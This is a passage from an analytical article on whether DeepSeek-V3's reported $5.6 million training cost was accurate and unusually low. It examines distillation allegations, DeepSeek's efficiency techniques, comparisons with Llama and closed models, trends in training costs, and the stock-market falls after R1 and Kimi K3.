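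Calling $1.6 billion the true cost of V3 is the opposite mistake. Patel and colleagues compared quoting the $6 million to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. Their analogy justifies counting experiments and salaries, but not charging one model for an entire fleet of servers that can also be used for other work.

The fleet figures can support DeepSeek's number. Over four years, 60,000 chips supply about 2.1 billion GPU-hours, of which V3's final training run used 2.788 million, or 0.13%. If the servers and their operation cost $2.54 billion over those four years, each GPU-hour costs about $1.21, and V3's share comes to $3.4 million. The real price per useful hour would be higher, because chips stand idle some of the time and an H800 is worth more than an H20. Even so, DeepSeek could have had a $1.6 billion fleet and completed V3's final training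 run for under $6 million.

People made the second mistake worse by repeating it carelessly. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Heise pointed out that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation. SemiAnalysis thought H100s made up only a fifth of DeepSeek's Hopper chips.

### Did DeepSeek borrow from its rivals' models?

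Distillation from another company's model could be another hidden cost. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays at most the other company's usage fees and gets some of the benefit of research that may have cost billions, but its own GPU-hours would not include that research.

OpenAI made this allegation in the week of the market fall. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that the company told the *Financial Times* it had seen evidence of distillation, which its terms of service forbid competitors to do, and was reviewing the indications. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. But OpenAI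 published no proof, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said in February 2025 that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled from some Western models, but he gave no specifics.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in the exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model, V3, had trained on web pages and so had taken in any AI-generated text already on them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, told the magazine that he could not be completely sure, but that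 other laboratories had got good results with DeepSeek's method without needing OpenAI's examples.

That is decent evidence about R1's reasoning but weaker evidence about V3, because successful repetitions of the reinforcement learning reveal little about the base model's data. Copied text would also be hard to trace. Lambert observed that so many ChatGPT answers were already on the web that OpenAI would have trouble proving DeepSeek had taken them from its service on purpose.

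Anthropic made a second accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers for reinforcement learning, and suggest harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions. It also said it had traced the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek through technical data on their requests.

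This accusation is more specific than OpenAI's, but outsiders cannot inspect the data behind it. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with DeepSeek and cited the campaigns as an argument for the export controls it supports. Anthropic did not connect the activity to V3 or R1, so the accusation is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained those models.

Any direct payments for distillation would have been very small next to the $5.576 million. OpenAI's most expensive reasoning model of the time, o1-preview, cost $60 per million tokens of output, according to prices listed by Taboga. At that price, a billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning would need, would have cost $60,000. Distillation could not have replaced pretraining, because V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text would have cost $148 million at GPT-4o's price of $10 per million.

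Smaller amounts of data can still matter in post-training, where a good set of examples changes a model's behaviour quickly. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune R1 and the smaller models distilled from it, so 150,000 exchanges with a strong model would be useful to a project of that kind. If V3 owed part of its ability to distillation from OpenAI's models, then $5.6 million was enough only because somebody else had already paid to develop that ability.

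The same is true, to a lesser degree, of legitimate borrowing. Followers can read the leaders' papers and skip experiments that have already failed. Sometimes they benefit just from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for this advantage in their data, since a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% hardly differs from OpenAI's share. They drew no firm conclusion because they had data on only three companies, with wide margins of error.

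### Misleading or misread?

Hassabis made the best-known complaint about the figure in an interview at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He called the idea that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", because the company seemed to have reported only the final training round, a fraction of the total (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*). He was right about the fraction, but DeepSeek had said the same thing six weeks earlier and had never claimed that $6 million paid for the whole development. Hassabis added that Google's Gemini models were more efficient than DeepSeek's relative to their training cost. He gave no figures, so readers could not test his claim as they could test DeepSeek's.

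Even Lambert, a specialist, at first blamed the wrong party. He wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a note, after a reader pointed out DeepSeek's caveat, that he had mostly meant the public's reaction. He still considered it deceptive to price a model by the rental cost of its final run. Yet researchers commonly estimate the final-run cost of American models too, as Cottier and colleagues did for GPT-4, and the figure is useful for comparing how efficiently two developers train. It becomes deceptive when someone presents it as the cost of inventing the model.

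DeepSeek made that misunderstanding easier. The report's abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning the excluded experiments. The introduction calls $5.576 million the "total training costs", puts "only" in front of the sum, and describes the model as economical several times. Lambert thought this emphasis was natural for a Chinese company that was short of chips and so had more reason to boast about its efficiency than about the size of its cluster. DeepSeek also knew what the excluded research had cost and chose not to publish that amount.

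Even so, DeepSeek states the caveat plainly in the main text, one sentence after the dollar figure. It chose a flattering measure and labelled it correctly. Most of the people who mistook $5.6 million for the cost of building V3, or of running the company, were repeating the figure without the caveat.

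## Was V3 unusually cheap for its time?

Judging how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3 requires comparing its final run with other developers' final runs. V3's run cost far less than the published figures for models of similar quality. It is harder to tell whether the run also cost less than the best American developers would have paid for a similar one by late 2024, because they publish very little about their training.

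### How DeepSeek saved money

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes six methods relevant to this question. They save different resources, and the last two in the table did not reduce the GPU-hours of the final run.

| Method | What it saves or improves | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture of experts | Arithmetic for each token | Earlier designs by others, refined by DeepSeek |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | Chip time lost to uneven work | DeepSeek, 2024 |
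| 8-bit arithmetic | Time per multiplication, and memory | Others' work on smaller models |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | DeepSeek, using some earlier scheduling ideas |
| Multi-token prediction | Quality gained from the same text | Adapted from a 2024 proposal |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory when people use the model | DeepSeek-V2 |

Most of the saving comes from the mixture of experts. In each layer with experts, a routing step compares the token's internal representation with a reference vector for each expert and picks the eight closest matches. The layer adds their outputs, weighted by closeness of match, to the output of one shared expert that handles every token. Google had used a similar design in GShard several years earlier. DeepSeek's version has more and smaller experts, and V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, compared with 8.9% for V2.

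V3 needed an eighteenth of the arithmetic of an equally large model that used all its parameters for every token. Such a model would presumably also have been better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about twofold, taken from earlier research on mixtures of experts in general.

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind while the other chips sit idle, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance, called an auxiliary loss, to the error that training minimizes, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek added a correction, b, to each expert's matching score, s. The eight experts with the highest s + b receive the token, but the model weights their outputs by s alone. After each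 training step, the program lowers b by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones.

DeepSeek tested this on a model with 228.7 billion parameters. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. The improvement may not have come from removing the penalty, because a small model trained with a penalty on whole batches of text, instead of on each text separately, did just as well as one trained with the new method. V3 itself kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance.

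The 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most multiplications save memory as well as time, but they cover only a narrow range. Developers usually fit a large array into that range by dividing all its values by the same scale factor, so one very large value pushes the rest towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale factor for every 128 values, or for every 128-by-128 block of parameters. The chip also loses precision when it adds up many 8-bit products, and the error reached nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. The engineers therefore moved the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms.

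DeepSeek tested training with 8-bit numbers on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each, and the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training. Other researchers had already trained models with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that this works on an extremely large model, though another developer could have done it earlier without publishing.

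DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule let its chips calculate and communicate at the same time. Without any overlap, they would have been idle roughly half the time. DualPipe splits the work on each batch into short pieces and runs two batches together, so a chip computes on one while the network carries data for the other. It also feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends, which shortens the idle periods but requires the cluster to hold two copies of the parameters. Parts of DualPipe come from an earlier method, ZeroBubble. The engineers also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest links.

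With multi-token prediction, V3 learned to predict the next two tokens at each point in a text. This takes slightly more computation but gets more learning out of the same text. Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed a version of the idea in 2024. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 228.7 billion parameters, the technique raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, though the MMLU score again fell by about a point. After training, DeepSeek can remove the component that predicts the second token, or keep it to generate answers faster.

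Multi-head latent attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to use, by compressing what it stores about the text so far. A conventional design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576, or 57 times fewer. Raschka writes that the technique can preserve quality better than the usual alternative at the same memory saving. However, it requires more arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the attention calculation in V3 takes as much computation as the rest of the model once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

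### Other models' final runs

The cleanest comparison is with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta released in July 2024, five months before V3. Meta reports that training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. That is 11 times V3's total, on the same generation of chip and with about the same amount of text.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the mixture of experts. Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter for every token, so it needed 405 ÷ 37, or about 11, times as much arithmetic per token. By the usual rule of thumb, Meta's chips averaged about 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second and DeepSeek's about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. DeepSeek therefore got hardly more work out of each GPU-hour with 8-bit arithmetic and elaborate scheduling than Meta got with ordinary 16-bit training. Those techniques made up for the extra communication that a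 mixture of experts requires. Without them, the GPUs would have spent more time waiting, and much of the saving in arithmetic would have been lost.

V3 also did better on most tests. When DeepSeek tested both models, V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU and the Llama model scored 84.4%. Meta measured 85.2% for its model, still below V3. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek measured 61.6% for V3 and 49.0% for the Llama model. Some of V3's lead probably comes from its training text, because DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming since V2. The Llama model was very slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. But even if the two models were only equal, V3 reached that level with an eleventh of the GPU-hours.

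Llama 3.1 70B is closer to V3 in cost. Its training took 7.0 million GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as V3's, and Meta measured its MMLU score at 79.3%. Epoch AI used this comparison when it attributed V3's advantage to better design and perhaps better data.

Only estimates are available for closed models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) estimates the cost of several final training runs at cloud rental prices, based on work by Epoch AI. The table also shows what the known GPU-hours would cost at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour.

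| Model | Release | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Stanford HAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | – | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | not published | – | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 30.84 million | $62 million | $170 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.0 million | $14 million | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million | – |

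Taboga compares V3's $5.576 million with the three estimates in the last column and finds it far lower, but notes that DeepSeek's efficiency was mostly self-reported and that others doubted it. The gap is partly due to different GPU prices. Stanford HAI's figure for Llama 3.1 405B implies about $5.50 per GPU-hour, while V3's is based on $2. These prices make the Llama run look 30 times as expensive as V3's, but at the same price per GPU-hour it is 11 times as expensive.

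Stanford HAI also lists 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, which is more than 11 times V3's compute. OpenAI has not published the number. Epoch AI sometimes infers a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores, and such an estimate cannot show how efficiently the developer trained the model.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei compared V3 with his own company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He described it as a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train" and had not depended on any larger one. He then argued in three steps:

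- The cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so by January 2025 a developer should have been able to match it for a third or a quarter of the cost.
- V3 was worse than Sonnet, by about a factor of two "on the scaling curve". In other words, half of Sonnet's budget would already have bought a model as good as V3 when Anthropic trained Sonnet.
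- Together, the two factors make a V3-quality model about eight times cheaper than Sonnet, with no breakthrough.

Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He told ChinaTalk that people who had not been following the field had missed the earlier steps in a continuing fall in costs.

Eight times $5.576 million is about $45 million, so by this reasoning V3's cost was below the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. "A few" tens of millions could mean $20 million or $50 million. Amodei's confidence suggests that Sonnet cost less than $45 million, but he declined to give the figure, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

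His own dates also make the test easier for DeepSeek to pass. He put V3's training in November and December 2024 and described comparable American models as 7 to 10 months older. At a fourfold annual decline, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 over 7 months and 3.2 over 10 months, rather than the factor of four used in the eightfold figure. The next table shows how much Sonnet must have cost for V3 to be cheaper than the trend, depending on the time between the two training runs and how far V3 trailed in quality.

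| V3's gap to Sonnet on the scaling curve | 7 months apart | 10 months apart | 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | $13 million | $18 million | $22 million |
| Factor of 2 | $25 million | $35 million | $45 million |
| Factor of 4 | $50 million | $71 million | $89 million |

The answer depends mostly on the size of the quality gap between V3 and Sonnet, which is a matter of judgement. DeepSeek's benchmarks put V3 roughly level with Sonnet, though slightly behind on software engineering. Amodei said that Sonnet was well ahead in many internal and external tests, especially in real-world coding, and that putting the gap at a factor of two was generous to V3. V3 was probably ahead of the trend if it was level with Sonnet, but almost certainly not if it was behind by a factor of four.

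Besides running a competitor, Amodei had another reason to play V3 down. His essay argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China, and such controls would look less effective if a Chinese company had made a breakthrough despite them. Hugging Face's commentary *Anthropic CEO* remarked that the essay moved from belittling DeepSeek's technology to strongly advocating the controls. But Amodei also called V3 "the real innovation" of the two releases, praised its engineers for pushing mixtures of experts further than before, and accepted that V3 had cost a good deal less than comparable American models.

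Epoch AI reached a similar view in its analysis of V3 and R1. Its best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American developers in how efficiently its software used chips, based on a comparison of V3 with their models.

The same test can be run on models with public cost estimates, but the result depends heavily on which estimate is used. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and a fourfold annual decline over that period would cut costs by a factor of 11. If GPT-4 cost $79 million, as Stanford HAI estimated, matching it should have cost about $7 million by December 2024. V3 cost slightly less and was a better model, so it was somewhat ahead of the trend. But if GPT-4 cost $40 million, as Cottier and colleagues calculated from hardware depreciation, the expected cost is only $3.5 million, and V3 was on trend only if its higher quality made up for the difference.

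V3 was far cheaper to train than Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama run would have cost $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and adjusting for five months of the trend lowers that to about $35 million, still more than six times V3's cost. But Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token, which made the model expensive for its quality, so Llama is a poor guide to what the most efficient developers could do in 2024.

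### How fast do training costs fall?

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess that covered both better methods and better chips. Researchers usually measure improvement in methods, called algorithmic efficiency, by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result.

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7-fold a year, and Amodei, whose team at OpenAI published the result, put the annual figure at 1.68. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which averages about 2.5-fold a year.

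These rates don't include the falling price of chips. Stanford HAI cites Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a fixed level of hardware performance falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as much performance as it did the year before. Combined with Ho and colleagues' rate, this would cut training costs about 3.6-fold a year, close to Amodei's guess.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at a higher rate from benchmark scores. Its method separates the improvement that comes from more compute from the improvement that comes with time. Using Meta's first Llama models, it estimates that capability rises by 0.18 points for each unit of the logarithm of compute, and by 0.30 points a year when compute stays fixed. A year of better methods is then worth as much as multiplying compute by

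e<sup>0.30 ÷ 0.18</sup> ≈ 5

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 10. The estimate based on the Llama 2 models is a factor of 4, with an interval from 1 to 10. The two estimates for the frontier in algorithmic quality, as opposed to capability, are 8 and 4. Amodei's rate falls within these ranges, but so do rates that would make V3 look ordinary and rates that would make it look remarkable.

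Gundlach and colleagues questioned whether a single annual rate makes sense. They trained small language models with and without certain improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so one group of changes saved a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7. At small scale, all the improvements they examined together reduced compute by less than a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

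The rest of the gain appeared only as models grew. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older type called the LSTM after 2017. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was a factor of 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower level that takes more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the compute budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and from a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing compute between model size and training text.

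This counts against Amodei's argument that V3's cost was on trend. By 2024, all the leading developers had both changes, so neither can explain why a model trained late in the year would cost less than one trained in the spring. If this is right, the long-run average overstates the progress to expect over a few ordinary months, and V3's saving looks more unusual. But Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had only 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of what V3 uses for each token, so their results for frontier runs depend on a very long extrapolation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also had too little data to test whether progress is faster at large scale, and assumed that it is not.

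If efficiency gains grow with scale, developers with the most compute benefit most from them. That would favour American companies with larger clusters over DeepSeek. It would also make small experiments a poor guide to the savings in a training run the size of V3's.

### The case for a real break

People who thought V3 was a break with the past generally compared it with Llama. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quoted the day after V3's release, wrote that this level of capability was supposed to need a cluster of about 16,000 chips. DeepSeek had used 2,048. He thought V3 would be "a highly impressive display of research and engineering under resource constraints" if it also held up in ordinary use. *A Review of DeepSeek Models’ Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) likewise describes V3 and R1 as comparable to the best GPT models while using "only a fraction of training resources".

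There is a good argument for comparing V3 with Llama, because Amodei's trend is based on models whose costs and methods are secret, so a university or a smaller company could not have followed it. Before December 2024, the best training method published in detail produced a model that cost $62 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek published a method that produced a model for $5.6 million, with better results on most tests. Amodei wrote that tenfold improvements happen only "every once in a while", and V3 amounted to one for developers outside the leading companies.

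The methods suggest steady progress, though. The main saving came from a type of model that Google had described years before and that DeepSeek had already used in V2. Most of the new engineering let DeepSeek use a sparser version without wasting chip time. An elevenfold gap opened in five months largely because Meta had not adopted this design for its largest model.

Compared with the best closed models, V3's training cost was probably within a factor of two of the trend, above or below. This estimate uses Amodei's rate of cost decline and quality gap, and assumes that Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million. When costs fall fourfold a year, they halve in six months, so DeepSeek may have been half a year ahead of its American rivals in training efficiency or, as Epoch AI believed, half a year behind.

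## Why did markets fall on 27 January 2025?

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of $279 billion in September 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Reuters put the new loss at $593 billion. The $4 billion difference seems to come from using different closing prices, $118.58 and $118.42, for about 24.5 billion shares.

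The wider market fell much less than Nvidia. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.1%, while the Philadelphia semiconductor index lost 9.2%, its biggest drop since March 2020 (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Shares in some companies that equip or power data centres fell more than Nvidia's.

| Company | What it sells | Change on 27 January |
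|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data centre equipment | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Software and data centre capacity | −13.8% |

Other shares rose. Apple gained 3.3%, Meta gained 1.9%, and large companies with low valuations gained 1.7% as a group (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*).

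### Why the reaction came a month late

The $5.576 million figure had been public since late December, but for weeks it did no visible harm to Nvidia's shares. They closed at a record $149.43 on 6 January (Leswing, *Nvidia shares hit record*). DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, when American exchanges were closed for a holiday. Two days later, AI shares rallied because President Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

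Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's American store. That Sunday, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI. People who would never read a technical report could now try the product, and they heard about its cost at the same time. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model" and compared this with the billions that American companies had invested, although the $5.6 million covered only the final training run.

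AI shares were also expensive. Nvidia's share price had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, reaching 56 times earnings. That price made sense only if profits kept growing fast. ING (2025) noted that professional investors in some surveys had named the largest American technology companies as the most crowded trade. When many investors own the same shares, a small change of opinion can leave many sellers and few buyers.

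Other news that day included a threat of tariffs on Colombia and upcoming central bank meetings and company earnings, but none of it explains why Vertiv's shares fell 30% while Apple's rose.

### The inference, step by step

Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters that DeepSeek's success could mean less demand for chips, power plants and large data centres. Spelled out, the argument seems to have been:

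1. DeepSeek trained a model near the frontier for under $6 million.
2. It can also run the model cheaply for its users.
3. Other developers can do the same.
4. The industry will therefore need fewer chips than it had planned to buy.
5. Large technology companies will cut their capital expenditure, and Nvidia's sales will disappoint.

Only the first step depends on the $5.576 million figure. That figure looked far smaller beside technology companies' capital expenditure than beside the cost of another model's final training run.

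The second step relies on R1's prices. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. A low price does not prove a low cost, since a company can sell at a loss. But R1's weights (its parameters) were free to download, so anyone could rent chips and offer the same model. Taboga points out that the cost of renting those chips therefore limited what anyone could charge for it.

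Free weights and published methods also support the third step. By 31 January, Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft had announced that they would offer R1 on their platforms, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek’s open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin*.

Nothing DeepSeek had published could establish the fourth step. The number of chips the industry needs is the amount of AI work multiplied by the chips needed per unit of work. V3 and R1 were evidence about the chips needed per unit. If that number falls tenfold, the industry needs fewer chips only if the amount of work grows less than tenfold. Several analysts said that day that cheaper AI would increase demand. The fifth step then depends on the budgets of a few companies.

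Another worry was that a Chinese rival giving its model away would take business from American developers. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (2025) discussed this pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, though Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face told the magazine he did not think they were in deep trouble, because the lasting advantage lay in applications. This worry can't have been the main cause of the fall. Alphabet and Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a rival chatbot, fell 4.2% and 2.1%. Vertiv and Vistra do not compete with DeepSeek, and their losses fit a fear of lower demand for computing. Share prices cannot show whether investors cared more about cheap training or cheap use, since both would mean fewer data centres.

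### What Nvidia, the analysts and the laboratories said

In a statement published by Investing.com in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), Nvidia praised R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", meaning that a model gives better answers when it does more computation while answering. Nvidia added that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not comment publicly until February, when he said investors had thought AI consisted of pretraining followed by use, and had overlooked the computation used to teach models to reason, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*. Huang was defending Nvidia's sales, but a reasoning model does write many more tokens for each answer than an ordinary chatbot.

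Most of the analysts quoted that day thought investors had overreacted. The brokerage Bernstein argued that even a tenfold saving would offset only about a year's growth in the cost of models. That implies much faster growth than the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues had measured for final training runs, at which a tenfold saving would offset about two years and seven months of growth. Analysts at Cantor described the fear as "peak spending on GPUs" and recommended buying Nvidia.

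Brian Colello of Morningstar kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. That was 9% below Friday's closing price and 10% above Monday's, so by his estimate the shares were overpriced even before the DeepSeek sell-off. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager at Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, also defended the company. He told Reuters that DeepSeek's model was for phones and PCs, not data centres, but the full R1 is far too large to run on a phone or PC.

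The heads of the American laboratories talked more about competition than about chips. Amodei argued in his essay on export controls that V3's cost was on trend. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. OpenAI's actions and Altman's remark were responses to R1's price and free weights, and would have made sense whatever V3 had cost to train.

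### The same shock without the cheap training

In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and share prices fell again. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the two episodes. He measures returns over one trading session in 2025, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, and over two sessions in 2026, from 15 to 17 July. The 2026 window starts the day before K3's release because investors reacted to K3 almost at once, whereas they had reacted late to R1.

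| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | – | −35.1% |
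| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The broad indices moved almost identically in both falls, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets the first fall as a reaction to news about how much computing AI requires. If developers could train and run a model like R1 for a fraction of the expected cost, analysts had overestimated future chip sales.

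K3 gave investors no such reason. Moonshot did not claim unusually cheap training, and it charged $15 per million tokens of output, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above the price of some slightly weaker models. K3 also used a lot of tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga therefore attributes the second fall to the arrival of one more credible supplier at existing prices. Zhipu and MiniMax were the most exposed to this competition because they sell similar models and little else. Zhipu had offered the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved little.

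The American companies' share prices also support this reading. In January 2025 Nvidia fell four times as much as Alphabet in percentage terms, while in July 2026 it fell less than either Alphabet or Meta. The Chinese side of the comparison is weaker, because Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed when R1 came out, so nobody knows how it would have affected their share prices.

Investors still feared lower chip demand in 2026. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that they worried about it after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and that a semiconductor index lost about 10% over the week. But onvista's *Neue China-KI verstärkt Kursrutsch bei Chip-Aktien* (2026) describes K3 as worsening a slide in chip shares that had already begun. The July losses probably reflected both K3's release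 and news unrelated to Moonshot.

Taboga declines to call either effect causal because other events overlapped with both windows. Both fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a general repricing of chip companies and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. His figures are plain price changes, not adjusted for other events. Those events could have pushed prices up as well as down, so he does not treat the losses as upper limits on the effect of a release. The choice of dates also involved some judgement. The futures for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet public companies, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges that may have had few buyers and sellers.

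His caution seems slightly excessive for January 2025. Earnings season cannot explain why Nvidia fell 17% and Vertiv fell 30% on a day when Apple and Meta rose. DeepSeek almost certainly caused most of the fall, although the exact share is unknown.

### Who gained from R1?

Other researchers have used event studies to try to remove the effect of general market movements. They estimate the return a share would normally have earned, given how the whole market moved, and call the difference from its actual return abnormal. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a small event study, found a significant negative reaction to R1 among American semiconductor companies.

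Yue Zhao's *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (2026) looked mainly at companies that use AI. American firms that had discussed generative AI on their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2% relative to firms that had not. An earlier draft gives the window as 21 to 28 January and the total gain as about $200 billion for 733 firms. Over the same days, AI model developers and computer hardware makers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The users' gains did not reverse in the following month.

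The gains were larger at firms that were short of money and at firms with confidential information to protect, which can run a downloaded model without sending data to anyone. Both findings suggest that R1's low price and free weights mattered to investors. The developer's training costs don't matter to a company that only wants to use the model. However, the measured gains may also reflect the Stargate announcement and the partial recovery on 28 January, which both fell within the period measured.

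Investors usually welcome better models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranks companies by how closely their shares follow growth in the use of AI. Around new releases from frontier developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. This result suggests that R1's release was unusual, though it doesn't contradict the losses of January 2025, because the ranking is not a list of chipmakers.

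### How long the fall lasted

Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by Nukta. That rise recovered more than two-fifths of the loss. On 18 February, three weeks after the fall, the shares traded above $143, higher than they had been just before it, according to a Japan Times (2025) column that declared the panic over.

Nvidia's shares did not pass their January record until 25 June, when they closed at $154.31. They had fallen again in the spring, to a low of just above $94 in April. Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* attributed the fall partly to American trade restrictions. DeepSeek can have caused little of this delay, because the shares had already recovered their January loss once.

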